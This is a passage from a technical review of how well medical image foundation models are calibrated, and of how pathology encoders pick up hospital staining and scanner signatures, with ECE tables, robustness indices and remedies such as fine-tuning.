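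Two of the retinal datasets are small. Retina, which covers cataract, glaucoma and other eye disease, has 336 training images, and IDRiD, which sorts diabetic retinopathy into five grades, has 329. APTOS2019 uses the same grades and has about 3,700 images. The tissue datasets are CRC100K (nine types of colon tissue), TCGA-Lymph (about 30 cancers) and BraTS-Path (six regions of brain tumours). The X-ray datasets are RSNA-Pneumonia, POLCOVID and COVID-Rad, and the last two include COVID-19.

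### Which encoders were better calibrated

Each cell below gives the ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling. The last two columns show the specialised encoders: the MAE and DINOv2 versions of RETFound for retinal images, CTransPath and UNI for tissue, and MRM and RAD-DINO for X-rays.

| Dataset | ImageNet-21k | DINOv2 | BioMedCLIP | RETFound-MAE, CTransPath or MRM | RETFound-DINOv2, UNI or RAD-DINO |
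|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 7.5 → 6.1 | 15.4 → 12.9 | 8.4 → 6.5 | 4.4 → 4.3 | 8.6 → 9.8 |
| IDRiD | 11.5 → 7.5 | 9.4 → 7.5 | 10.2 → 8.6 | 4.8 → 5.2 | 8.8 → 7.3 |
| APTOS2019 | 12.4 → 7.9 | 8.3 → 5.9 | 4.1 → 3.0 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| CRC100K | 19.9 → 8.2 | 6.2 → 4.5 | 10.2 → 7.8 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 3.2 → 3.7 |
| TCGA-Lymph | 5.5 → 3.2 | 1.5 → 0.7 | 2.5 → 0.4 | 1.4 → 0.9 | 7.0 → 2.2 |
| BraTS-Path | 13.8 → 4.0 | 2.1 → 1.3 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 7.9 → 2.9 | 1.6 → 1.4 |
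| RSNA-Pneumonia | 3.3 → 3.0 | 3.3 → 3.0 | 2.8 → 0.8 | 2.1 → 1.7 | 1.3 → 0.8 |
| POLCOVID | 22.4 → 10.0 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 3.2 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 7.9 | 3.4 → 2.5 |
| COVID-Rad | 7.9 → 7.7 | 7.3 → 6.1 | 1.1 → 1.0 | 6.7 → 7.3 | 1.5 → 0.4 |

Huang and Razavian conclude that pretraining without labels on high-quality images of the relevant type usually improves calibration. Before temperature scaling, a specialised encoder had the lowest ECE on seven of the nine datasets, and BioMedCLIP had the lowest on the other two. After scaling, specialised encoders had the lowest ECE on only five.

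The exceptions are large. UNI had the highest ECE on TCGA-Lymph, and CTransPath's ECE on BraTS-Path was nearly four times DINOv2's. Huang and Razavian suggest this is because the pretraining images did not match the task images. MRM did worse on POLCOVID than DINOv2, which was not specialised for X-rays.

A low ECE can also be misleading. RETFound-MAE had the lowest ECE on Retina but the worst Brier score of the five, 0.67. Half of the training images in that dataset show normal eyes, and each of the three disease classes makes up a sixth. A model that predicted those frequencies for every image would be calibrated, and its Brier score would also be 0.67. On IDRiD, RETFound-MAE had a Brier score of 0.73, while a model that always predicted that dataset's class frequencies would score 0.74. The probes on this encoder were well calibrated largely because they made few confident predictions.

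The case for specialised pretraining is stronger on the Brier score, which reflects how well a model distinguishes between patients as well as how well it is calibrated. Before correction, RETFound-DINOv2, UNI and RAD-DINO each had the lowest or joint-lowest Brier score on every dataset of the image type they specialise in. UNI classified 94% of the BraTS-Path patches correctly, compared with 84% to 87% for the other four encoders. RAD-DINO reached an AUC of 0.93 on POLCOVID, and the next best encoder, BioMedCLIP, reached 0.86.

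RETFound-DINOv2 gained much less. It had the highest AUC on APTOS2019, at 0.92, but BioMedCLIP reached 0.91 and DINOv2 0.90. On Retina, its AUC was 0.77, lower than the 0.80 of the encoder trained on labeled everyday photographs.

### What recalibration changed

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 39 of the 45 combinations of encoder and dataset. Huang and Razavian stress that it did not close the gaps between encoders, and that encoders with a high ECE before scaling generally still had a higher one afterwards. On all three tissue datasets, however, the difference between the highest and lowest ECE fell by at least half, from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points on CRC100K and from 12.2 to 2.7 on BraTS-Path.

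The tissue datasets are the best place to judge temperature scaling, which should not change accuracy, because accuracy there stayed within one percentage point. Some retinal results cannot come from temperature scaling alone. DINOv2's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.60 on APTOS2019 and from 0.80 to 0.57 on IDRiD, and dividing the logits by one number could not lower it that much. Perhaps Huang and Razavian retrained these heads with fewer images or different settings. On APTOS2019, DINOv2's ECE improved from 8.3% to 5.9% while its Brier score worsened from 0.36 to 0.67, about the score of a model that ignores the image.

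Label smoothing was less dependable. Huang and Razavian tried four strengths on each dataset and kept the best, but ECE rose in 24 of the 45 combinations. Smoothing tended to help poorly calibrated probes and harm well-calibrated ones. On CRC100K, it cut the ImageNet-21k probe's ECE from 19.9% to 8.8% and raised the CTransPath probe's from 3.0% to 12.9%. Lowering the training targets below 100% makes a probe underconfident if its confidence was already about right.

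The choice of encoder therefore also affects calibration, but ECE before recalibration is a poor basis for that choice. On TCGA-Lymph, CTransPath had a much lower ECE than UNI (1.4% against 7.0%), but after temperature scaling the difference was 1.3 points. UNI classified 82% of the patches correctly, against 76% for CTransPath. If labels are available for recalibration, it makes more sense to recalibrate each candidate first and then compare both Brier scores and ECE.

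### Better calibration without smaller prediction sets

Huang and Razavian built prediction sets with two conformal scores. The first, LAC, is 1 minus the probability of an answer. The second, RAPS, is APS with a penalty for answers far down the ranking. Coverage met its target in every case, so the encoders could differ only in how many answers their prediction sets contained.

Recalibration did not make the prediction sets smaller. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves LAC sets unchanged, as it did in the intensive-care study by You and colleagues. With more classes, it can change the order of scores between patients, but better calibration does not necessarily make the sets smaller.

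Set size depends more on how well a model tells diagnoses apart. Huang and Razavian observe that more accurate models tended to have smaller sets. They report much smaller sets for UNI and RAD-DINO but little improvement for RETFound, which matches the differences in accuracy and AUC. UNI's sets were among the smallest for tissue images, even though it had the highest uncorrected ECE on TCGA-Lymph.

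The evidence for smaller sets is hard to check because Huang and Razavian plot the set sizes but don't tabulate them. They write in the captions of the main plots that set size shows no clear trend by pretraining source or method, which seems to conflict with their conclusion. In the X-ray caption, they also credit RadImageNet, which is not among the encoders compared.

### Why a linear probe can be well calibrated

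A linear probe has a built-in tendency towards calibration on the data that trained it. If training reaches the minimum of the usual cross-entropy loss without a penalty on the weights, the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's constant is zero. For class $k$, with predicted probability $p_{ik}$ and label $y_{ik}$ for image $i$, this means

$$\sum_i (p_{ik} - y_{ik}) = 0$$

The average predicted probability of each diagnosis then equals its frequency in the training set. The corresponding condition for the weights makes the errors uncorrelated with every number in the representation. These conditions rule out simple kinds of error but do not guarantee calibration at every confidence level.

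What happens on new images from the same population is a question of generalization. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the problem in two:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + |\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}|$$

This always holds. Their experiments supplied two further observations, that ECE on the training set is usually close to zero, and that the difference between the two ECEs is no larger than the difference between test and training error. Together, these put a rough ceiling on the test ECE:

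$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim |\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}|$$

If a probe misclassifies 10% of training images and 12% of test images, its test ECE should be at most about 2%. A large network that memorises its training images and misclassifies 12% of test images could have an ECE of up to 12%.

Carrell and colleagues trained networks of several designs on synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. One transformer, trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 pictures, was well calibrated early on, when its test error was still above 20%. Later it fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, and its test ECE rose until it was close to its test error. Networks trained on fresh pictures throughout stayed well calibrated. Carrell and colleagues present the ceiling as an empirical pattern with exceptions, and did not test pretrained encoders.

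Whether a probe counts as small depends on the amount of data. A ViT-Large produces 1,024 numbers per image, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can normally fit any labelling of 336 images perfectly. Using a linear probe therefore does little to prevent overfitting on Retina or IDRiD, where the average uncorrected ECE was about 9%. The average was 2.6% on RSNA-Pneumonia, which has far more images than the probe has weights.

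The ImageNet-21k encoder had the highest ECE on seven of the nine datasets, although its probes had the same form as those of the other encoders. On BraTS-Path, its ECE of 13.8% was close to its error rate of 12.7%, as expected if the head has fitted its training data and assigns almost full confidence to every answer. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, which also suggests overconfidence.

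The CRC100K results fit less well, with an ECE of 19.9% and an accuracy of 69%. For the ceiling to hold, the probe would need to classify about 89% of the training patches correctly. A 20-point gap between training and test accuracy is surprising for a head with about 9,000 weights trained on up to 100,000 patches. Either the test patches differed systematically from the training patches, or the head was already poorly calibrated in training. Training errors would show which, but Huang and Razavian do not report them.

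They attribute the problem to supervised pretraining. But ImageNet-21k and DINOv2 differ in their images as well as in their use of labels. Minderer and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they compared SimCLR models with supervised ResNets. A fair test would be to pretrain the same network on the same images with and without labels.

### What happens outside the original population

Huang and Razavian do not say how they divided the images into training and test sets, or whether they kept all images of one patient together. The counts they list for POLCOVID's training set add up to 4,809, the size of the whole collection. If patches from one slide are in both sets, the test is easier than one on new patients. They give margins of error for accuracy but not for ECE, so the small ECE differences in the table may be due to chance.

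No test set is described as coming from a hospital absent from training. POLCOVID's images come from 15 Polish hospitals, so some of those hospitals could have been held out for testing. Coverage met its target everywhere, which also suggests that the calibration and test images came from the same pool.

COVID-Rad contains 6,012 images labelled "lung opacity", exactly the number of pneumonia images in RSNA-Pneumonia, so these are presumably the same X-rays. RSNA-Pneumonia dates from 2018, before COVID-19 existed, so COVID-Rad's COVID-19 images must come from elsewhere. A probe could separate lung opacity from COVID-19 partly by recognising the source of each image, and its confidence would look justified until it was tested on patients from a single hospital.

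In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) used a few labelled images to adapt models that match images to text, such as the general-purpose CLIP, and then tested them on other image collections. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 7.8% to 9.0% for BioMedCLIP on X-rays, but from 6.2% to 28.2% for QuiltNet, a tissue model. The tissue test was severe because the new collections also had different classes.

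Sharifdeen and colleagues agree that medical pretraining generally helps. But their tables include CLIP only on retinal images, where the advantage was small. BioMedCLIP and the best version of CLIP both had an ECE of 3.9%, while PLIP, which was trained on tissue images, had an ECE of 3.4%. Medical pretraining does not guarantee good calibration, since MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays and still had an ECE of 24.0% on them. The ranking of calibration methods on the original data did not predict their ranking on the new datasets, with an average correlation of −0.06.

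It is also unclear which network design to choose. Hekler and colleagues found that fine-tuned convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on medical images, but their networks were pretrained on everyday photographs. Huang and Razavian varied the pretraining images, kept the encoders frozen, and set out to compare only transformers. Neither study shows how well calibrated a convolutional encoder pretrained on medical images would be.

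### Building calibration into adaptation

Models that match images to text can also be adapted by prompt learning. These models turn a phrase for each class, such as "a chest X-ray image of a pneumonia patient", into a vector, compare it with the image's vector, and convert the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. Prompt learning replaces most words of the phrase with vectors that a developer trains on a few labelled images, while both encoders stay frozen. It requires access to the text encoder, so a hospital that receives only image representations cannot use it.

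Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models*, found that ordinary prompt learning improved accuracy but often worsened calibration. The vectors for different diagnoses became more alike, and about 22% of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 90%. They added two terms to the training loss. The first, SMAC, compares the average probability of each class, $\bar{p}_c$, with a smoothed version of its frequency $f_c$:

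$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SMAC}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \left| \bar{p}_c - \left[(1-a) f_c + \frac{a(1-f_c)}{K-1}\right] \right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $a$ sets the amount of smoothing. The other term, angular separation, is the average cosine similarity between the text vectors of different classes, so reducing it pushes those vectors apart.

SMAC constrains only averages, so a model that predicted the class frequencies for every patient could satisfy it almost perfectly. The smoothing also has no effect when every class is equally common, because the expression in square brackets then equals $1/K$ for any value of $a$. Basu and colleagues trained on eight images per class, so smoothing could matter only when a batch happened to be unbalanced. This probably explains why SMAC barely differed from MDCA, an older loss without the smoothing, when they combined each with cross-entropy.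 The average ECE on tissue was 6.80% with SMAC and 6.86% with MDCA.

Four models were tested on three tissue and two chest X-ray datasets. The largest gain came on tissue, where adding SMAC to label smoothing cut the average ECE from 8.49% to 1.85% and raised average accuracy from 78.0% to 79.5%. Adding angular separation as well gave a higher average ECE of 2.53%. With focal loss, which gives less weight to easy images, SMAC raised the average ECE from 4.18% to 16.95%.

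On X-rays, the two terms together improved BioMedCLIP's calibration but lowered its accuracy. With cross-entropy, ECE on the COVID-19 dataset fell from 6.6% to 4.0%, and accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9%. MedCLIP's ECE on the same dataset stayed at about 27% with every loss, and its accuracy hardly changed, so training the prompt seems to have had little effect on that model.

Sharifdeen and colleagues tried a different term that widens the margins between the correct class's logit and the others and limits how much those margins vary. It gave the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on the original data but in only 4 of 12 on new collections. On tissue, it made calibration worse even on the original data, because it raises confidence and the tissue models were already overconfident.

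## Hospital signatures in pathology representations

Huang and Razavian did not report how their probes performed at a new hospital. This omission matters particularly in pathology, because how a tissue slide looks depends on both the patient's disease and the laboratory that prepared the slide. Pathology encoders represent both, and a head can base its prediction on either.

### How a slide reveals its hospital

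To make a digital slide, a technician cuts a thin section from a block of preserved tissue, stains it and scans it. The usual stains are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. Laboratories differ in section thickness, dyes, staining times, scanner optics, image compression and scanner software. These differences leave traces in the image, which together make up the hospital signature.

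Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, built a collection in which slides of the same tissue differ in little besides staining and scanner. For each of 14 soft-tissue tumours and similar-looking conditions, they cut 30 adjacent sections from one block and sent one to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for staining. They then scanned the returned slides on three scanners.

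Networks picked up hospital signatures before pathology had foundation models. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to classify cancers did so with more than 86%. Some of this accuracy may come from biology, since hospitals treat different patients. To separate the effects of biology and staining, *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* took slides from one hospital and introduced a difference in tumour type and an artificial difference in staining.

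*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains that training without labels rewards a model for capturing any recurring feature of its images, including technical traces. Many pathology encoders learn by RAD-DINO's student–teacher method, which trains a model to match different crops of the same image. The crops share the same dyes and scanner, so the hospital signature helps the model match them, as the tissue does. Developers randomly alter the crops' colours to make the signature less useful, but these changes don't imitate every difference between laboratories.

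Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, examined lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals with an encoder called Phikon-v2. They clustered the representations without labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clusters scored 0.46 for agreement with the hospitals and 0.00 for agreement with the presence of cancer. Representations from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud of points, while those from each of the two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate cloud.

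### Counting neighbours

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen proposed a way to measure this in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They chose five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centres from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection that had slides for 20 of the 25 combinations. They took ten slides from each of those 20 and ten patches from each slide, then ran the 2,000 patches through ten foundation models.

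For each patch, they listed the 50 nearest neighbours and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. The robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

$$R = \frac{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n}{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of patch $i$'s 50 neighbours that share its cancer type, $C_i$ is the number that share its centre, and $n$ is the number of patches. Suppose a patch has these ten neighbours:

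| Invented neighbours | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 4 | 1 |
| Other cancer type | 3 | 2 |

Five neighbours share the cancer type and seven share the centre, so this patch alone would give an index of 5/7, or 0.71. In the study's data, the cancer types and the centres had the same mix of group sizes, so a representation that encoded neither would score about 1.

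Virchow2 had an index of 1.2, and every other foundation model scored below 1. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74. A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with only 83%. A regression on Virchow2's representations still identified the centre in 96% of cases and the cancer type in 79%, so an index above 1 does not mean that the hospital signature is absent.

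Parts of the design may inflate the accuracy for centres. De Jong and colleagues don't mention keeping all ten patches of a slide in the same cross-validation fold, so the regression may sometimes have relied on features of the slide rather than the centre. Some centres, such as the International Genomics Consortium, also collect tissue from elsewhere and are not single hospitals.

De Jong and colleagues also traced individual errors back to the hospital signature. When a nearest-neighbour classifier gets a patch wrong, the neighbours with the wrong label caused the error. The researchers call such a neighbour a same-centre confounder if it comes from the same centre as the patch. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so 20% of the misleading neighbours would be same-centre confounders by chance. Among the closest misleading neighbours,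 the share was above chance for every model and above 95% for Phikon-v2. A colon patch was liable to be misclassified as breast tissue because it resembled breast slides from the same hospital.

### A second index with the same name

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, which introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They used it to test 20 foundation models. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the authors work, all 20 models had robustness deficits, and a patch's hospital of origin could be predicted from their representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. *Nature Communications* published the final version of the paper in June 2026.

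PathoROB also has a "robustness index", but with a different formula. It ignores neighbours that share both the diagnosis and the hospital, and neighbours that share neither, because neither kind shows which factor brought the patches together. With $SO$ for the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and $OS$ for those with another diagnosis from the same hospital, the index is

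$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

For the ten invented neighbours, the new index is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. It runs from 0 to 1, while the old one has no upper limit. If $SS$ is the number of neighbours that share both factors, the old index equals $(SS + SO)/(SS + OS)$. For the same neighbours, it exceeds 1 exactly when the new index exceeds 0.5. When $SS$ is high, the old index can also be close to 1 even if $SO$ and $OS$ differ by a large factor. Raising $SS$ from 4 to 40 in the example moves the old index from 0.71 to 0.95, while the new one stays at 0.25.

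*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that scores on the new index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in the preprint. Virchow2's average of about 0.86 is not a decline from its earlier 1.2, which was measured on a different index.

Several of PathoROB's authors work for Aignostics, a Berlin company that sells pathology AI. Its model competes with the ones in the benchmark, and *Atlas 2* (2026) presents that model and its smaller versions as the most robust available. A company that helps design a test can build its products to do well on it, even if it scores everyone fairly. However, the data and code are public, and others have rerun the test. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reproduced every published score it checked to within 0.004, except that of the encoder H-optimus-0.

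### When a head learns the hospital instead of the disease

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of patches from two hospitals, and 90% of the first hospital's patches show tumour but only 10% of the second's. A head that recognises only the hospital would assign a 90% probability of tumour to every patch from the first and 10% to every patch from the second. It would be right 90% of the time at 90% confidence, so its ECE would be zero.

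If half of each hospital's patches later show tumour, the same head will be right 50% of the time but still 90% confident, giving an ECE of 0.40. Temperature scaling on held-out patches from the original collection would not prevent this, because the head is already calibrated on those patches.

A real head combines the hospital with the tissue, which can produce errors that look absurd to a pathologist. Suppose the tissue in a patch favours tumour by 20 to 1, which would mean a 95% probability of tumour if tumour and normal patches were equally common. If only one in 1,000 training patches from that hospital showed tumour, a head that had learned both facts would multiply 20 by 1/999, get odds of about 0.02, and call the patch normal with 98% confidence. BIFOLD describes a similar case, in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital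 that the model associated with healthy tissue.

PathoROB tests for shortcuts by training linear probes on a series of datasets, which range from one where hospital and diagnosis are unrelated to one where the hospital determines the diagnosis. The total number of patches for each hospital, and for each diagnosis, stays the same throughout. The test patches are balanced, so a probe that relies on the hospital to predict the diagnosis loses accuracy.

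Grisi and colleagues repeated the test and expressed each loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. In a two-class task, where chance is 50%, a fall from 95% to 79% is a loss of about 35%, and a fall from 60% to 50% is a loss of 100%. They also tested four encoders that represent a whole slide at once, using prostate biopsies from two hospitals. The average loss over the whole series was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. The loss is presumably larger when hospital and diagnosis match completely.

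### A margin for every patch

PathoROB's index leaves out many patches. On Camelyon, its set of lymph-node tissue from two hospitals, the index uses 11 neighbours per patch. Most patches contribute nothing because all 11 neighbours share their diagnosis and hospital. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the encoder, so the index compares encoders on different patches. It also ignores how close each neighbour is and does not score individual patches.

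They propose a margin, called CRoMa, that searches outwards from each patch until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind. With $d_{SO}$ for the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and $d_{OS}$ for the average distance to the five nearest with another diagnosis from the same hospital, the margin is

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

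A patch with distances of 0.3 and 0.2 has a margin of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that the patch lies closer to the wrong diagnosis from its own hospital than to the right diagnosis from another one. The table shows eight of the encoders on Camelyon:

| Encoder | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches at or below zero | Average margin of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
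| CONCH | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.48 | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| UNI2-h | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% | −0.21 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2 (everyday photographs) | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 |

Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, but CONCH had nearly twice as many patches with negative values. For all 20 pathology encoders, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average on this dataset and two others. DINOv2 had a higher median than 11 of the 20, although it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours. Training on tissue slides can evidently strengthen the hospital signature as well as the biological information in a representation.

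The margin adds little for ranking encoders. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the index's on Camelyon. Ranking encoders by how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier can identify the hospital gives almost the same order, with a correlation of −0.94. The margin and the index were also about equally good at predicting which encoders would be most affected in the shortcut test. The margin's correlation with the results was 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones.

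The margin is useful because it can identify particular patches, such as those from a rare tumour type or one laboratory's slides. Grisi and colleagues have not yet shown that patches with low margins are the ones a head gets wrong. Unlike neighbourhood consistency, the margin requires the diagnosis and hospital of every patch, so nobody can compute it for a new patient before diagnosis.

### Correcting the colours or the numbers

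The oldest remedy, stain normalisation, adjusts each image to match the colours of a reference slide. One common method estimates each dye's colour and its amount in every pixel, then redraws the image in the reference colours. Stain normalisation doesn't correct differences in sharpness or compression between scanners, and it may remove colour differences that matter for diagnosis. Chai and colleagues note that it often performs worse than training on images with randomly altered stains.

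Batch correction adjusts the representation instead. In its simplest form, it subtracts a hospital's average representation from the representation of each of that hospital's patches. Filiot and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work. When they plotted representations of the same tissue from seven scanners, the clouds of points had similar shapes and seemed to differ mainly in position, as if each scanner had added its own constant to every representation.

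Subtracting each hospital's average is safe only if the hospitals have similar patients. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and the first hospital's scanner adds 0.5. If half of each hospital's patches show tumour, the averages are 1.0 and 0.5, and subtracting them gives every tumour a value of 0.5. But if 90% of patches show tumour at the first hospital and 10% at the second, the averages are 1.4 and 0.1. A tumour then gets 0.1 at the first hospital and 0.9 at the second. The gap between the hospitals' tumour values has grown from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed direction, because the subtraction removed the effect of their different tumour rates along with the scanner's effect.

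De Jong and colleagues make the same argument in general terms and doubt that anyone can remove a hospital's influence afterwards without bias. Ebbert and Della Corte report that, in the PathoROB preprint, even combining stain normalisation with batch correction did not eliminate the drop in performance. BIFOLD says such methods reduce the risk substantially, so they are worth trying where hospitals have a similar mix of diagnoses.

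### Retraining the encoder to ignore the scanner

Fine-tuning has raised the index more reliably. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten encoders and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. None of the five Dutch hospitals in the Camelyon data had contributed to the fine-tuning. Every encoder improved, but by different amounts. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.02 to 0.70, while the original Phikon reached only 0.24.

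Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off with performance, based on combined rankings over many tasks, but their calibration results are less favourable. The table gives the ECE, in percent, on a set of tissue-classification tasks.

| Encoder | PathoROB index | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 4.5 → 3.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 3.7 → 2.5 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 3.6 → 3.2 |
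| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 → 0.89 | 3.4 → 3.2 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 2.4 → 2.3 |
| AquaViT | 0.79 → 0.88 | 5.2 → 5.3 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 → 0.92 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
| Phikon | 0.48 → 0.63 | 5.1 → 5.4 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 → 0.87 | 3.0 → 3.7 |

ECE fell for five encoders and rose for the other five, so a more robust representation did not reliably produce better-calibrated heads. Most of the changes are small enough to be noise.

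Filiot and colleagues released two of the fine-tuned models but had not published the method by September 2026. In November, a team published a method called SPECTRA, which uses a public collection in which the same array of 46 tissue types was stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners. Researchers have aligned the resulting 91 slides, so each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them.

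At each training step, SPECTRA picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations. The encoder has to match each location under one combination to the same location among all 900 under the other. Those 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the match. SPECTRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, which make up less than 5% of the encoder's total.

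This raised the index of all seven encoders in the study, by 0.05 to 0.37. The gains are somewhat overstated, because the team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Performance also improved on separate tests of gene activity and slide classification. But ECE rose for four of the seven encoders, and for Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h the rise was larger than the variation between training runs. Waiv's method had improved UNI2-h's calibration, so the effect on calibration depends on the training method as well as the encoder. A hospital that switches to a fine-tuned encoder needs to retrain its heads and check their calibration again.

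Other methods need less computation because they change less of the model. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small adapter on strongly altered images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and trains the head to ignore technical variation. The benefit doesn't carry over to other tasks, because each new task needs a new head.

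### How far more pretraining data helps

In the PathoROB preprint, robustness correlated with the amount of pretraining data (0.69). BIFOLD reports that the models that did best were larger ones with more diverse data and ones trained on images and text together. Data from many laboratories should help because a signature that varies within the training data is harder to confuse with tissue, but quantity alone is not enough. Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides and had the lowest margin on Camelyon, while CONCH, trained on 21,400 slides and text, shared the highest.

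*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology models on eleven realistic kinds of image change. Medium-sized models such as UNI2 and Virchow2 were at least as robust as larger ones.

### Can the head simply ignore the signature?

A hospital signature in the representation does no harm if the head's output does not depend on it. For a linear head with weights $w$, the logit is unaffected if $w \cdot s = 0$, where $s$ is the change in the representation when a different hospital makes the slide from the same tissue.

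Training pushes the head towards this when each hospital supplies a similar mix of diagnoses, because knowing the hospital then doesn't help predict the label. The Camelyon data have such a mix, and a nearest-neighbour classifier recognises tumour with about 97% accuracy on both CONCH and Hibou-L, even though they are at opposite ends of the table of margins. Ebbert and Della Corte found something similar for individual slides in a small test on nine prostate biopsies from one hospital. Of seven encoders, HistoEncoder made it easiest to identify which slide a patch came from, with 90% accuracy, and was also the most accurate at grading patches from a slide it had not seen.

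However, the directions that separate hospitals may overlap with those that separate diseases, in which case a head cannot drop one without losing some of the other. De Jong and colleagues tested whether logistic regression, which learns its own weights, avoids this problem. Logistic regression tended to misclassify the same patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers often got wrong because of same-centre confounders. This suggests that it doesn't fully avoid the problem, although some of these patches may be hard to classify by any method.

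A head trained on balanced data also learns to ignore only the signatures of the hospitals in that data. A new laboratory may change the representation in a direction that never varied in training, so nothing in the training data pushed the head's weight on that direction to zero. Chai and colleagues trained heads on slides from a single hospital, where every slide had the same signature and so the signature could not have predicted the diagnosis. On slides stained at 74 institutions, average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses still fell from 94% to 84% with UNI2-h and from 91% to 74% with Google's Path Foundation.

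Those slides came from different patients, so staining may not explain the whole drop. But adding 121 of the varied slides to the training set significantly improved accuracy on the rest for UNI2-h, Path Foundation and CONCHv1.5. It made no significant difference for Virchow or for the two encoders that represent whole slides, which had lost less accuracy.

The signature is most dangerous when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. In TCGA, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code alone is enough to identify the diagnosis. After fine-tuning with SPECTRA, accuracy on one set of TCGA tasks fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. The experiments do not show whether the encoders lost a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores or real information about the tissue.

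If one hospital supplies only tumours and another only normal tissue, a classification head that recognises the hospital fits the training data as well as one that recognises the tumour. Testing on held-out patches from the same two hospitals does not distinguish the two heads either. Subtracting each hospital's average would also remove the average difference between tumour and normal tissue. To separate the two effects, the developer needs normal tissue from the first hospital or tumours from the second.

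## Checking a model at a new hospital with few local labels

A hospital that adopts a finished model can rarely change its training data, but it can label some of its own cases and count how often the model is right. Labeling takes experts' time, so the hospital should know the minimum number of labels it needs. That number depends mainly on how many separate quantities the hospital has to estimate from them.

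Suppose a model agrees with the local labels 90% of the time, and the hospital checks $n$ random cases. The standard error of the rate it observes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

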